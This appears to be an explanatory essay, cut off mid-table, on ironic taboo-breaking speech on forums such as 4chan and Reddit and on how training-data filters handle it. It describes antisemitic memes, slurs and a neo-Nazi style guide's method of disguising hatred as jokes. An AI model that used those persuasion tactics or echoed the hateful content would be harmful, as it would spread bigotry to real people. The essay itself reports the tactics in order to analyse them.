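# Ironic transgressive speech from online forums: how language models learn it, misread it and reproduce it

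## What is ironic transgressive speech, and why is it hard to read?

Ironic transgressive speech is taboo-breaking speech offered as a joke, a parody or a provocation, whether or not the speaker also means it. Friends have long talked this way in private. On some online forums, especially anonymous ones, it is the everyday register (a community's recognisable style of speech). Members post mock calls for violence, greet one another with insults, and recite offensive opinions they may or may not hold. A stranger reading one of these posts often has no good way to tell whether the writer is joking.

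That has become a practical problem for developers of language models, the programs behind AI chat assistants. The models learn from enormous collections of web text, including forums, and developers use other programs to separate acceptable text from the rest. Those programs usually have little information beyond the words of a post.

### Irony, sarcasm, banter, trolling

The textbook definition of irony is saying one thing and meaning the opposite. Machine-learning research still uses a similar definition. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), a study of how well models label text, defines an ironic statement as one whose intended meaning is "opposite to or incongruent with the literal meaning".

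*Pretence and Echo* (Popa-Wyatt, 2014) reconstructs the philosopher Paul Grice's account, the standard form of the view that ironic speakers mean the opposite of what they say. A man says "Bert is such a fine friend" about a friend who has been seeing his wife. The hearer notices that this is plainly false, and that the speaker knows the hearer knows it. So the speaker cannot be trying to deceive anyone and must mean something else, most obviously the opposite. But plenty of irony has no opposite to infer. Someone who asks a driver who never lets the tank drop below full, "Do you think we should stop for petrol?" is mocking the driver, and a question has no opposite. Grice himself also saw that blatant falsehood is not enough for irony. If you point at a car with a smashed window and remark that all its windows are intact, nobody will hear irony, because the remark expresses no critical or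 mocking attitude.

Many scholars regard sarcasm as a remark with a victim. *The Differential Role of Ridicule in Sarcasm and Irony* reports two experiments in which undergraduates read short passages and rated a target remark, one group as an example of sarcasm and another as an example of irony. In the first experiment, varying the amount of ridicule changed the sarcasm ratings but not the irony ratings. Scholars still dispute where to draw the line between the two. Dynel (2016), in *Pejoration via sarcastic irony and sarcasm*, keeps them apart but needs a third term, "sarcastic irony", for remarks that are both. Writers and readers also disagree about particular cases, so it helps to separate intended sarcasm, which the writer of the text labels as sarcasm, from perceived sarcasm, which a different person reading the text labels as sarcasm.

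Banter is what the linguist Geoffrey Leech called "an offensive way of being friendly". Peter Trudgill, explaining Leech's idea in The New European, says that good friends can drop politeness, and that taking a friend's insult as a joke proves the friendship. With enough use, the friendly meaning can become automatic. *The M-word* examines a Greek phrase that can mean either "dude" or a vulgar insult, and proposes that young men who are close hear the friendly meaning without having to work it out. People who tease each other can still disagree about what is harmless. For *Goading as a social action*, a researcher studied teasing emails among four people and then interviewed them. They mostly took the teasing as harmless, but they did not always agree on which messages were. On forums, banter made of insults, slurs or taboo phrases is in-group joking, as long as members use it with one another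 without hostile intent.

Around 2002, "trolling" meant luring people into pointless discussion, but it now often means plain abuse. In *Trolling in asynchronous computer-mediated communication*, Hardaker (2010) based a definition on how users applied the word in a 172-million-word corpus of unmoderated discussion, with examples from a newsgroup for horse owners. By this definition, a troll pretends to sincerely want to belong to the group but actually aims to cause disruption or conflict for their own amusement. Unlike banter, trolling depends on the target missing the joke.

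Hardaker's corpus also shows how the two overlap. Regulars rated trolls on quality, congratulated the subtle ones and wrote mock trolls to entertain one another. In one mock troll, the writer posed as a clueless owner whose horse was barely breathing but who could not call the vet until the next week.

Ironic transgressive speech breaks a taboo and is presented as unserious, so a post may also be irony, banter or trolling. The definition leaves open whether the speaker believes the words, because usually nobody can settle that.

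### Echo or pretence

An invented post on a forum for residents of Ashby, a small town, reads in full: "Everyone from Millbrook should be banned from Ashby. No exceptions." Millbrook is the next town along. Calling for a whole population to be banned breaks a taboo, though a mild one in this case. If the author means the post as a joke, what is the author doing?

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson have one answer, first published in English in *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction* (1981). An ironic speaker echoes someone else's thought and shows, by tone or context, that she rejects it. If a friend promises to be ready at five at the latest, and you reply "Sure, you'll be ready at five", you echo his words. You can also echo a general norm. "You're so punctual!" echoes the norm that people ought to be on time. On this account, whoever wrote the Ashby post is echoing the sort of resident who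 grumbles about Millbrook people, and ridiculing that resident.

The theory also bears directly on taboo jokes. In *Irony and relevance*, Sperber and Wilson (1998) point out that anyone can echo a shared norm at any time, which is why ironic praise is so common, but a speaker can echo a view that goes against the norms only if speaker and hearer can both attribute it to particular people. For example, if John reaches the semi-final of a tennis tournament, "John was certainly knocked out early" works as irony when said to someone who predicted or hoped for his early exit, but not otherwise.

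A taboo statement is almost by definition a view against the norms. So if Sperber and Wilson are right, the Ashby joke works only if readers know of somebody in town who talks like that. Regulars do, but a newcomer has nobody to attribute the echo to and is left with the literal reading. This extends their argument to a setting they were not discussing, but it would explain why such jokes are so often misunderstood outside their own thread.

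Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig offered a rival account in *On the pretense theory of irony* (1984). They argued that the speaker pretends to be someone with poor judgment talking to an uninitiated audience, and intends the real addressees to discover the pretence. By this account, the author of the Ashby post is playing a small-town bigot in front of an imaginary crowd that agrees. On a public forum, the uninitiated audience is real, and includes newcomers, people who see a screenshot and, in effect, any software that collects the page.

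Wilson (2006) notes in *The pragmatics of verbal irony* that scholars have sometimes regarded the echo and pretence theories as indistinguishable. Defenders of the echo account grant that pretence may describe parody well, but object that it leaves out many other kinds of irony. Popa-Wyatt combines the two, arguing that by pretending to hold one view, often a caricature, the speaker echoes another that somebody really holds or might hold. This fits the Ashby post well, since the pretended view is total expulsion and the echoed one is some neighbour's milder complaint about parking.

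Under either theory, the hearer has to infer the speaker's attitude. Grice's version similarly depends on a shared assumption that the speaker could not possibly mean the words. Anonymous strangers can't make that assumption about each other, because some of them do mean such things.

### One post, four readings

The same two sentences about Millbrook can be at least four different acts.

- A sincere demand. The author has complained about Millbrook for months in the same flat tone, and the replies discuss how a ban might work. Nothing is ironic here.
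- A parody. An hour earlier another member blamed Millbrook drivers, at length, for the full car park. The author inflates the complaint until it is silly. Echo and pretence both handle this comfortably.
- A dare. Each member in the thread is trying to outdo the previous post, or to find out what the moderators will leave up. The author has no opinion about Millbrook and is not mocking anyone who has. Neither theory of irony has much grip on this case, which is a good reason for a category wider than irony.
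- A half-believed joke. The author would never close the road but does resent the visitors, and joking is a cheap way to say so.

The last reading, in which the speaker partly holds the view, is hard to explain with any theory in which the speaker means either the sentence or its opposite. It is also hard to explain as pretence, since a person who partly holds a view is not simply pretending to hold it. Sperber and Wilson's account explains it most easily. They treat irony as an attitude, and attitudes come in degrees, so we should expect borderline cases. They cite Mark Antony, who sounds a little more ironic each time he repeats that Brutus is an honourable man.

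Because the words are the same in every reading, the difference lies in the speaker's history, the audience and the thread. In a 2014 study by Wallace and colleagues, described in *Effectiveness of Data-Driven Induction of Semantic Spaces and Traditional Classifiers* (2019), three students labelled each of about 3,000 Reddit comments as ironic or not, and could call up the surrounding discussion. The researchers' classifier, which worked without that discussion, went wrong on the comments for which the students had asked to see it. Readers' backgrounds also matter. According to *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (2023), a review of how researchers evaluate humour and irony, much irony assumes knowledge that only one social group shares, and perceptions of irony vary with generation and nationality even among speakers of one language.

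Asking the author does not settle much either, because trolls and people wrongly accused of trolling both deny it. Only one poster in Hardaker's corpus openly declared an intent to troll, and Hardaker allows that this may have been an attempt to save face after a hostile reception. She also notes that speakers may not fully understand their own intentions, which is roughly the position of the half-joker in Ashby.

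### Poe's law and the missing tone of voice

Internet users call this problem Poe's Law. In August 2005, during an argument about creationism on christianforums.com, one member told another it was good that he had included a winking smiley, or people might have thought he was serious. A member named Nathan Poe coined the name in his reply, which said that without a smiley or some other blatant sign of humour, any parody of a creationist will fool someone. Users have since extended the law to extreme views of every kind. Many later uses also claim more than Poe did, since he said only that *someone* will mistake the parody, which is compatible with most readers getting it.

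The advice behind the law was old by then. In 1983 a poster on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, warned people against sarcasm and recommended the sideways smile. The best-known cue today is "/s" at the end of a post, which began as a mock HTML closing tag for "sarcasm" and was later shortened. Other communities use a tilde, alternating capitals, or "Kappa", the name of a smirking face on the streaming site Twitch.

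These cues help when writers use them, but a deadpan joker has reason not to. In the pretence theory's terms, a "/s" also reveals the pretence to the uninitiated audience, which ruins the joke. The tag also doesn't prove that a post is ironic, because an author who sincerely wants Millbrook people out can add "/s" and point to it when someone objects.

In *Egocentrism over e-mail*, Kruger and colleagues (2005) ran five experiments on how well people convey tone by email. In one, a member of each pair sent the other short statements on everyday topics, some serious and some sarcastic, either by email or by voice. Senders in both conditions expected their partners to judge about 78% of the statements correctly. Partners who heard the statements judged about 73% correctly, while those who read them in email judged about 56% correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

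Kruger and colleagues trace the overconfidence to egocentrism. A writer hears the sarcastic tone while typing and finds it hard to imagine a reader who does not. Friendship may not correct this, since Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) argue in *The closeness-communication bias* that closeness can lead people to overestimate how well they communicate. The 56% figure is a baseline for short, mild statements with no thread around them. Regulars who know the author should do better on their own forum, but a stranger reading a single post without context probably does about that badly.

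### The machine-learning terms

Language model training has two broad phases. In pretraining, the first and longest, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant and shapes its behaviour.

Before pretraining, developers usually run a data filter, a rule or classifier that decides which documents stay in the corpus. One common kind uses a toxicity classifier, which scores each text, often between 0 and 1, for how abusive or hateful it appears. The classifier flags every text that scores above a threshold the developers choose. Its errors are misses, which are hostile texts it passes as harmless, and false alarms, which are harmless texts it flags as toxic.

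Suppose the Ashby forum has 100 posts, of which 20 are hostile and 80 harmless, and the threshold is 0.5.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile (20) | 15 | 5 (misses) |
| Harmless (80) | 10 (false alarms) | 70 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hostile, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of hostile posts that the classifier flags, 15 of 20, or 75%. F1 combines them into one number that stays low if either is low:

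F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Researchers prefer F1 to plain accuracy when hostile posts are rare, because a program that flags nothing would still be right about most posts. Here it would be right about 80 posts in 100, compared with about 85 for this classifier.

If we raise the threshold to 0.8 and the classifier flags only 10 posts, 9 of them hostile, precision rises to 90%, recall drops to 45%, and F1 falls to 0.60. False alarms fall from ten to one, but misses rise from five to eleven. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

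This arithmetic assumes that we know which 20 posts are hostile. In practice the labels usually come from annotators, who may have read each post without its thread. If they labeled the Millbrook post hostile because they took it for a sincere demand, but its author meant it as parody, a classifier that correctly lets it through is counted as missing a hostile post.

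## What do forum communities use it for, and do they mean it?

Most research on ironic transgressive speech concerns Reddit and 4chan. Reddit is a collection of user-run discussion pages called subreddits, where members post under usernames and vote each other's comments up or down. 4chan is an imageboard, a forum where every new thread has to start with a picture, and it has no accounts. Its boards include /b/, for any topic, and /pol/ ("politically incorrect"), for politics. Researchers have counted posts on these sites, read threads closely and tracked how words changed. They agree fairly well on what the joking does for a community, but much less on whether the posters mean it.

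### Standing among strangers

Almost nobody on 4chan knows who is talking, unlike the regulars on a small-town forum. For *4chan and /b/*, Bernstein, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues collected two weeks of activity on /b/ in the summer of 2010, about 5.6 million posts in 482,559 threads. Just over 90% of the posts carried the default name "Anonymous". The comparable figure was 18.6% on Slashdot, a technology site that also allows unsigned comments. 4chan offers a password-based signature that lets users prove two posts share an author, but only about 5% of the posts used it, and some of those were part of a running joke in which many people shared one signature.

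The site also deletes threads once newer ones push them off the last of the board's fifteen pages. A reply moves a thread back to the top. The median thread lasted 3.9 minutes and spent five seconds on the first page, and 43% of threads got no reply.

So a poster has no reputation to rely on and a newcomer has no official archive to study, which leaves only the writing to show who belongs. Bernstein and colleagues describe correct slang as an entry-level sign of membership. Regulars tell anyone who gets it wrong to "lurk moar", meaning to read for longer before posting. One of their tests was to type the three stacked triangles from the *Legend of Zelda* video games. The figure came out crooked when a newcomer copied it from an earlier post, and only someone who knew the right character codes could post it straight.

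The triangles are harmless, but an offensive in-joke can also separate regulars from newcomers. A visitor who objects to an insult or takes a mock threat seriously has shown that they are new. Peters and Allan's *Weaponizing Memes* quotes Nissenbaum and Shifman, who write that the acts may be derogatory, but the shared language is "a constant signal of affiliation".

/b/ also deletes threads quickly, so a joke lasts only if people find it funny or shocking enough to save and post again. Bernstein and colleagues think this helps explain why the board produced so many widely copied memes. Anonymity makes it easier to experiment, since a joke that flops doesn't hurt its author's reputation. Bernstein and colleagues also suspect that deletion encourages people to post, because a thread disappears unless someone replies, but they did not test this hypothesis.

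The vocabulary also changes quickly. To track the changes, one group of researchers used about 213 million posts from /pol/ and 26,305 articles from Encyclopedia Dramatica, a satirical wiki that documents this subculture in the same offensive style. They split both collections, which covered 2012 to 2020, into two-year slices and trained a separate word-vector model on each. These models place words close together when people use them in similar contexts. For each of the 5,000 most common words, the researchers counted how many of its 20 nearest neighbours were new since the previous slice. They also picked out common words missing from a list drawn from English-language books. After removing names and noise, they had 33 words, and they read a selection of these in context.

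On /pol/, "kek" is a word for laughter, and until 2016 it was used much like "lol" and "haha". Between 2016 and 2018 it was used more like "god", "lord" and "satan", because posters had built a mock religion around it. It then went back to meaning laughter. The researchers attribute this to outsiders picking up the joke, so that it no longer marked insiders. Many of the other slang words name groups of people, and regulars often apply the insulting ones to themselves. The standard term for a newcomer on 4chan is "new" with an anti-gay slur attached. This is in-group joking rather than reclaiming a slur, because the speaker need not belong to the group the slur targets.

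A word-vector model can show that "kek" moved from laughter to religion and back. It can't show whether anyone prayed.

### Who the joke is on

A sense of belonging usually requires outsiders. Milner (2013) gathered thousands of threads from 4chan and Reddit, most heavily between April and December 2011, and read them along with the captioned pictures posted in them. He used critical discourse analysis, a method of close reading to identify whose point of view a text treats as normal. He describes both sites as following a "logic of lulz". "Lulz" is a corruption of "lol", meaning detached amusement, often at someone else's distress.

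A series popular on Reddit captioned a stock photograph of a Black businessman. The top line led the reader to expect a racist stereotype, and the bottom line replaced it with something respectable, such as investing in residential development. In Milner's reading, the punchline catches the reader in a lazy assumption, but the joke only works on people who already know the stereotype, and the series treats a successful Black man as a novelty.

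4chan was blunter. In one thread, someone posted a drawing of a white figure marked "you" facing a crowd of minorities, and challenged others to draw a fort in the gap between them. Most entries relied on stereotypes, but the thread's favourite relied on them less and was the most elaborate, with towers, lasers and underground bunkers. It's hard to say what the winning artist believed, but the drawing is good evidence that the thread rewarded effort and inventiveness, and that taking part meant playing along with a racist premise.

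Milner found that almost nobody in these threads contested the race jokes, but users who identified themselves as women argued back against the jokes about women. Some did so in the same style, making their own mocking pictures or collecting sexist comments on the subreddit r/ShitRedditSays. That subreddit was so heavily ironic that other Reddit users debated whether its members were serious, and one concluded that the members probably no longer knew.

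This is Milner's own interpretation of threads he chose from a single period, and he gives no counts. It is useful evidence of what forms the jokes took and who answered them, but it is weak evidence of how common each form was. Milner says he could not tell earnest racism from a pose, either from the pictures or from the threads around them.

The target can also be almost nobody in particular. In *Us and (((Them)))*, a version of their article *(((They))) rule* (2020), Tuters and Hagen traced the habit of putting a name inside triple parentheses. It began in 2014 with an antisemitic podcast that played an echo effect over Jewish-sounding surnames. In 2016 it spread on Twitter as a way of marking journalists as Jewish. Tuters and Hagen used an archive of /pol/ to count what posters put inside the parentheses from June 2016 to early 2019.

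| Inside the brackets | Times used |
|---|---|
| they | 84,303 |
| them | 43,664 |
| their | 16,516 |
| you | 14,065 |
| media | 13,093 |
| soros | 1,841 |

Pronouns appear inside the triple parentheses far more often than people's names. In a post that Tuters and Hagen call typical, "they" are whoever is supposedly hiding that the Earth is flat. Tuters and Hagen argue that this vagueness makes the sign useful, because people with different grievances can all use it against an enemy nobody has to identify.

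Like the researchers, I would be cautious about reading the counts as a sign that the meme had lost its antisemitism. The counts record the pronoun but not whom the poster meant by it. Posters also kept using the meme against Jews by name, and the idea of a hidden elite that controls everything is itself an old antisemitic story.

Transgressive joking also gives posters an excuse when they are challenged. In October 2012 Reddit closed a subreddit for sexualised photographs of women taken in public without their consent, after a journalist exposed the man behind it. By November a new subreddit was posting the same kind of picture under the pretence of fashion criticism, with cheerful remarks about the women's shorts and dresses. Milner reports that it had 17,000 subscribers by early 2014. On 4chan, the /b/ board has long carried a notice at the top that everything posted there is fiction and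 that only a fool would take it as fact. When someone posted what looked like a pilot's suicide note, promising to crash a full flight, one reader cited the notice as proof that nothing would happen. Another asked whether he seriously believed the disclaimer was always true.

### A cover for belief

Some people who use that excuse are lying. The clearest evidence is a leaked 17-page style guide for writers at The Daily Stormer, an American neo-Nazi website run by Andrew Anglin. The site's system administrator had been sharing it in a chat channel to attract paid writers. HuffPost's *This Is The Daily Stormer's Playbook* made the guide public, and Salon (2017) summarised its recruiting tactics that December.

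Anglin tells writers to keep the tone light, because open hatred puts most people off. Slurs should sound half-joking, and readers who are not yet converted should be unable to tell whether the writers are serious. Writers should also mock the stereotype of the hateful racist, as though laughing at themselves. Anglin then adds that this is "obviously a ploy" and that he really does want to murder Jews. He also tells writers never to call for violence but always to laugh about it, because readers will assume a joke while part of their mind takes it seriously.

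The guide also bans slurs and rude language about other races from articles written in a serious tone. Anyone judging the site by its vocabulary would therefore have found the cleanest language in the articles that Anglin most wanted readers to take at face value.

The philosopher Kyle Adams argues that "sugar-coating" is a more accurate word than "cover" for what the guide describes. Sugar-coating means packaging an unacceptable statement with a reward so that people will swallow it. On this view, the humour works even on readers who see through it, because they still enjoy the joke. Anglin similarly compares his method to cherry flavouring in children's medicine.

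The guide makes clear what Anglin meant, but one document can't support the HuffPost reporter's broader claim that people who talk like this always mean it. The Daily Stormer had an editor, paid contributors and a stated aim of converting the public, unlike a stranger adding a bunker to a drawing on 4chan. Even Anglin was not always sincere. He boasts of announcing that the singer Taylor Swift was secretly a Nazi so that journalists would seriously explain why she could not be. His claims that the method works also deserve little weight, because he tells his writers to exaggerate every success.

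### Play that needs no belief

Samanani, Crockford and colleagues (2023) argue in *Animating irony* that people can join in transgressive jokes without holding a conviction behind them. On their account, taking part in a community like 4chan requires knowing the local rules well, and the pleasure is like that of improvised theatre, where each performer accepts what the last one said and adds to it. This is the dare in the Ashby example, where each post about Millbrook only has to outdo the one before.

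The custom of "trips" supports this view. 4chan numbers its posts in sequence, and regulars treat a post whose number ends in three identical digits as certified true. The phrase "trips of truth" occurs more than 24,000 times in the /pol/ posts that the vocabulary researchers collected. Hardly anyone can believe that a post's number makes it true, but people keep pretending to because they enjoy the pretence.

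Some posts on these boards are sincere, though. Bernstein and colleagues sorted 598 thread-opening posts from /b/ by type, and 10% asked for advice, often about intimate matters. People make these requests in the same crude slang as the jokes. The longest thread in the study's two weeks of data lasted more than six hours, and in it a self-described pagan answered questions about worship.

Researchers also cannot establish that posters are joking by asking them. Tuters describes self-declared trolls who told journalists that they had helped elect Donald Trump through "meme magic". When people pressed them to explain themselves, their standard answer was that they were only trolling, but someone who believed the claim and was embarrassed would say the same.

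Users who play along can also assent to a conspiracy theory without believing it. Tuters and Hagen borrow this distinction and argue that a user who plays along is at least assenting to the theory. They find it implausible that /pol/ users don't know where the triple parentheses came from. A poster can keep an antisemitic story in circulation without deciding whether it is true.

Samanani and colleagues also describe cases in which the joking ended in violence. The Boogaloo Bois, a loose American network of gun enthusiasts who look forward to a second civil war, took their name from a joke about the sequel to a 1984 breakdancing film. Misspellings turned "boogaloo" into "big luau", so members wear Hawaiian shirts. Most of their activity is memes and merchandise, but a few members have carried out or plotted attacks. In May 2022, days before he murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in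 Buffalo, New York, a gunman wrote online that the whole thing was a meme and that he was doing "a high quality shitpost", slang for a deliberately absurd joke. Before the attack, that message on its own would have looked like thousands of others.

The University of Exeter's *Toxic ideas online are spreading and growing through the use of irony*, a press release about an essay published in *Public Culture* in May 2023, is misleading about the essay's evidence. Its subheading mentions a survey, but the essay doesn't contain one. The essay interprets selected cases, ranging from American anti-slavery literature to Greek parties mocking a fallen socialist government, and does not measure how far toxic ideas have spread or whether irony is increasing. The cases show that ironic joking can coexist with deadly intent, but not how often it does.

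### Irony poisoning

A third possibility is that people start out joking and end up meaning it. Forum users call this "irony poisoning", a term that also covers people who have joked for so long that they lose track of which of their statements are sincere. The New York Times used the term in 2018 about a German man who had exchanged racist memes and Nazi greetings online before he tried to set fire to a house sheltering refugees. Anglin expected a similar change in his readers, with curiosity or "naughty humor" bringing them in and constant repetition persuading them.

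The problem with such life stories is that they start from the outcome. Reporters look into the man who set the fire and find the memes, but they don't look into the many people who shared similar memes and then lost interest. A man who enjoys racist jokes may also have been racist before he heard them.

Data about whole boards can't show whether ironic posting changed users' beliefs. 4chan moved visibly to the right during the 2010s, and large-scale irony poisoning is one possible explanation. Tuters and Hagen mention two others. The site may have been reactionary all along and hopeful scholars misread it, or /pol/ may have attracted extremists from elsewhere. Separating conversion from recruitment would require following the same people over several years, which anonymous posting prevents.

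Psychologists have tested parts of the idea in the laboratory, and the results depend a good deal on whether people tell the jokes or hear them. In *From Jest to Antipathy*, Hobden and Olson (1994) had participants tell jokes that disparaged lawyers, and those who freely chose to do so later reported more negative attitudes to lawyers. They attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own opinion, which people can relieve by changing the opinion. In *Telling Jokes That Disparage Social Groups*, Maio, Olson and Bush (1997) asked Canadians to recite jokes about Newfoundlanders, a common target of Canadian jokes. Those who recited disparaging jokes then gave more negative stereotypes of Newfoundlanders than those who recited harmless ones.

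Merely hearing such jokes seems to do less. Olson, Maio and Hobden (1999) ran three experiments on exposure to disparaging humour and reported null effects on stereotypes and attitudes. However, the jokes targeted men and lawyers, who are not particularly vulnerable groups.

Ford, Boxer and colleagues (2008), in *More Than "Just a Joke"*, tested whether sexist humour affects behaviour. Men read sexist jokes, neutral jokes or sexist statements that were not jokes, then said how much they would give to a women's organisation. Among those who read the sexist jokes, men who were more hostile to women offered less. Hostility made no such difference in the other two groups. In a second experiment, men watched comedy sketches and then divided budget cuts among student organisations. Hostile men cut the women's organisation's budget more after sexist sketches but not after neutral ones, apparently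 because the sexist sketches led them to think that others present would approve.

These findings give some support to a weaker form of irony poisoning than the name suggests. Telling disparaging jokes can shift what the teller reports shortly afterwards. Hearing them can give people who are already prejudiced a sense of permission, and Milner's 4chan threads, in which race jokes went almost unanswered, seem like a place where a reader would pick up that sense. But the experiments were short, used mild jokes in supervised settings, and did not follow people through months of daily joking on a forum. Anonymity could also weaken or strengthen the effect. Someone who can disown a post the moment it scrolls away may feel less dissonance, while a board where everyone appears to agree may make a stronger impression than a handful of jokes in a laboratory. No experiment described here showed that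 joking can turn an unprejudiced person into a committed extremist.

### Describing a community, judging a post

Each of the three accounts fits somebody. Anglin was hiding his beliefs, the people who certify truth by serial number are playing, and some joke-tellers do drift towards believing their jokes. When a post is unsigned, readers can't easily tell which kind of person wrote it.

Knowing a community can help a reader estimate how likely a post is to be a joke, but not determine whether a particular post is one. If the moderators in Ashby learned that 90 of the last 100 posts demanding a ban on Millbrook people were jokes, they could treat all 100 as jokes and be right 90 times, but they wouldn't know which ten were sincere. More text from the forum would make the 90% estimate more precise, but to identify the sincere posts they would need information about the particular author, such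 as earlier posts, a private message or a later act.

On 4chan, that information was mostly never public. *‘Who is /ourguy/?’* (2024), a study of how /pol/ users picture themselves as a group, traces memes because it is difficult to base research on individuals there. Software that collects forum pages has even less to go on than a researcher, since it can't question the poster and may save a single post without its thread. With enough posts, it could still work out, as the vocabulary researchers did, that "kek" meant laughter in 2014 and a joke god in 2017, but the text usually doesn't show whether a particular poster was laughing.

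## How much of it reaches training data, and what do filters remove?

Forum text usually reaches language models through Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages that a foundation of the same name has built up since 2007. Developers take snapshots of the archive, extract the plain text and discard most of it. Toxicity filters remove some of the text, but several cruder steps can also remove a forum joke.

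### From the thread to the file

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes its training data and the steps that produced it. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) explains how they made the Dolma corpus, which holds about three trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text. Suppose Common Crawl saves the Ashby forum page containing the Millbrook thread.

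A program strips out the page's code and keeps the words. Usernames, dates and the indentation that shows who is answering whom can vanish or turn into stray lines. Another program deletes paragraphs that recur across many pages. In Dolma, this removed about 70% of all paragraphs, mostly headers and navigation menus. The developers also dropped every paragraph that did not end in a punctuation mark. That rule suits menus and broken fragments, but it would also delete a post that ends in the sarcasm marker "/s" while keeping a deadpan one that ends in "No exceptions."

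Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, can also remove evidence that a text is a joke. Forum users repeatedly paste the same block of text for comic effect, a habit known as copypasta, and Soldaini and colleagues say their deduplication reduces it. If five hundred people post the same absurd rant and the corpus keeps one copy, nothing in that copy shows that it was a running joke.

Dolma also includes text taken directly from Reddit, using an archive of 378 million posts written between December 2005 and March 2023. To choose a format for threads, the developers trained small models on three versions of the data: each post as a separate document, replies joined into dialogues, and whole threads as single documents. The models trained on separate posts did best on a set of general tests, such as question answering, so Dolma stores each comment without the one it answers. Soldaini and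 colleagues suspect that the artificial formatting of the joined versions made the other models do worse. A comment parodying someone's rant about the car park would therefore appear in the corpus as a demand, without the rant that shows it is a parody.

The Millbrook post would probably not reach training data anyway. Dolma drops Reddit comments shorter than 500 characters and opening posts shorter than 400, and this one has 67. Those limits would exclude most one-line banter. Dolma also drops anything with fewer than three net votes, posts that moderators removed or authors marked "over 18", and everything from 26,123 subreddits that Reddit had banned or that carry adult content.

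### Three and a half years of /pol/

4chan's threads are harder to crawl because they are short-lived. When a thread drops off /pol/, 4chan archives it and deletes it seven days later. Common Crawl takes snapshots roughly monthly, so it would miss most threads unless another site had copied them.

For *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (2020), Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues checked the list of live threads every five minutes and fetched the finished copy of each thread from the archive once it left the list. They collected about 134.5 million posts in 3.4 million threads between 29 June 2016 and 1 November 2019. The dataset is missing 22 days because their system failed, and about 6% of threads were already gone when they tried to fetch them, apparently because volunteer moderators had deleted them.

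The dataset keeps much more context than Dolma's version of Reddit. Each line of the file holds one thread with its posts in order, and most posts have an ID that links everything one person wrote in that thread. But the dataset leaves out the pictures that 27% of posts included, and on an imageboard the picture often contains the joke.

The extra information doesn't show who is joking either. Posts on /pol/ show the flag of the poster's country, but posters can replace it with a "troll flag" from a menu. The most popular choice was "Nazi", on about 1.2 million posts. Some of the people who chose it were Nazis, and others found it funny.

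Papasavva and colleagues also scored every post that had text with Perspective, a Google toxicity classifier, and 37% scored above 0.5 for toxicity. This figure includes both hatred and in-group joking, since /pol/'s regulars greet each other with insults and classifiers of this kind rely heavily on swear words and slurs.

The whole dataset would also be small compared with a modern training corpus. At a guess of 50 tokens per post, it would contain 6.7 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of a corpus the size of Dolma. Reddit makes up 2.9% of Dolma, even after all the deletions.

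### How much toxic text do known corpora hold?

Estimates of how much toxic text reaches training data depend heavily on the classifier. Two studies measured toxicity in OpenWebText, an open imitation of the web text on which OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) found that 2.1% of OpenWebText documents scored 0.5 or more for toxicity on Perspective. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) used another classifier and flagged 16.5%.

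The higher figure is doubtful because the same method flagged 9.6% of the documents in peS2o, a collection of academic papers, but only 5.8% of those in C4, a corpus of ordinary web pages. The classifier is probably reacting to something other than abuse in the papers, perhaps medical and sociological vocabulary.

Two more estimates come from developers. DeepMind used Perspective to score passages of up to 100 tokens from the training text of its Gopher model (*Scaling Language Models*, 2021). Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft looked for pages that promote harm in Common Crawl and in two corpora derived from it, C4 and FineWeb (*Towards Safer Pretraining*, 2025).

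| Text | Measured by | Unit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher's training text | *Scaling Language Models* | short passage | 0.8% |
| OpenWebText | Gehman and colleagues | document | 2.1% |
| GPT-2's web text | Gehman and colleagues | document | 4.3% |
| Common Crawl, C4, FineWeb | Mendu and colleagues | web page | 2.1–4.1% |
| C4 | *What's In My Big Data?* | document | 5.8% |
| OpenWebText | *What's In My Big Data?* | document | 16.5% |
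| /pol/ | Papasavva and colleagues | post | 37% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the classifiers, thresholds and units differ. Still, in most of them toxic text makes up a few per cent of general web corpora, compared with more than a third on /pol/.

### GPT-2 and the banned subreddits

Gehman and colleagues also asked where the toxic pages came from. OpenAI had built GPT-2's training text from pages linked on Reddit, not from the comments. OpenAI did not publish the pages' addresses, but OpenWebText's makers published theirs, so Gehman and colleagues could look up each link in public Reddit archives and see which subreddits had shared it.

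At least 212,000 of OpenWebText's 8 million documents, about 3%, had been linked on subreddits that Reddit had banned or quarantined (restricted access to). OpenWebText and GPT-2's training data have at least 2.3 million pages in common. At least 63,000 of these shared pages had been linked on banned or quarantined subreddits, including 40,000 on r/The_Donald and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights.

These are minimum counts, because the records were incomplete. They cover what those communities read and shared. A link on r/The_Donald could lead to a mainstream newspaper, so the 63,000 documents are a poor measure of how much of the subreddit's own joking GPT-2 learned from.

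The finding does show a limit of blocking by subreddit. OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive subreddits, but the same page can be linked from several subreddits, and blocking one leaves the other links in place. Even after OpenAI filtered with this list and a list of bad words, GPT-2's training data had twice OpenWebText's share of toxic documents.

### Site lists and word lists

Developers mostly filter toxic text by web address, by word or by classifier, according to a review in *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024). Filtering by address is the simplest method. FineWeb and the training data for Meta's Llama 3 both leave out pages from sites on a blocklist. Blocklists are good at removing pornography but remove little other offensive text. They also keep or remove everything on a site, so they can't separate sincere threats from parodies of them posted there.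 The Ashby forum would almost certainly stay in the data.

C4 excludes every page that contained any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", originally compiled to keep a search engine's suggestions clean. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without this filter to find out what it removed.

| | Documents | Tokens |
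|---|---|---|
| Before the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| After the word list | 365 million | 156 billion |
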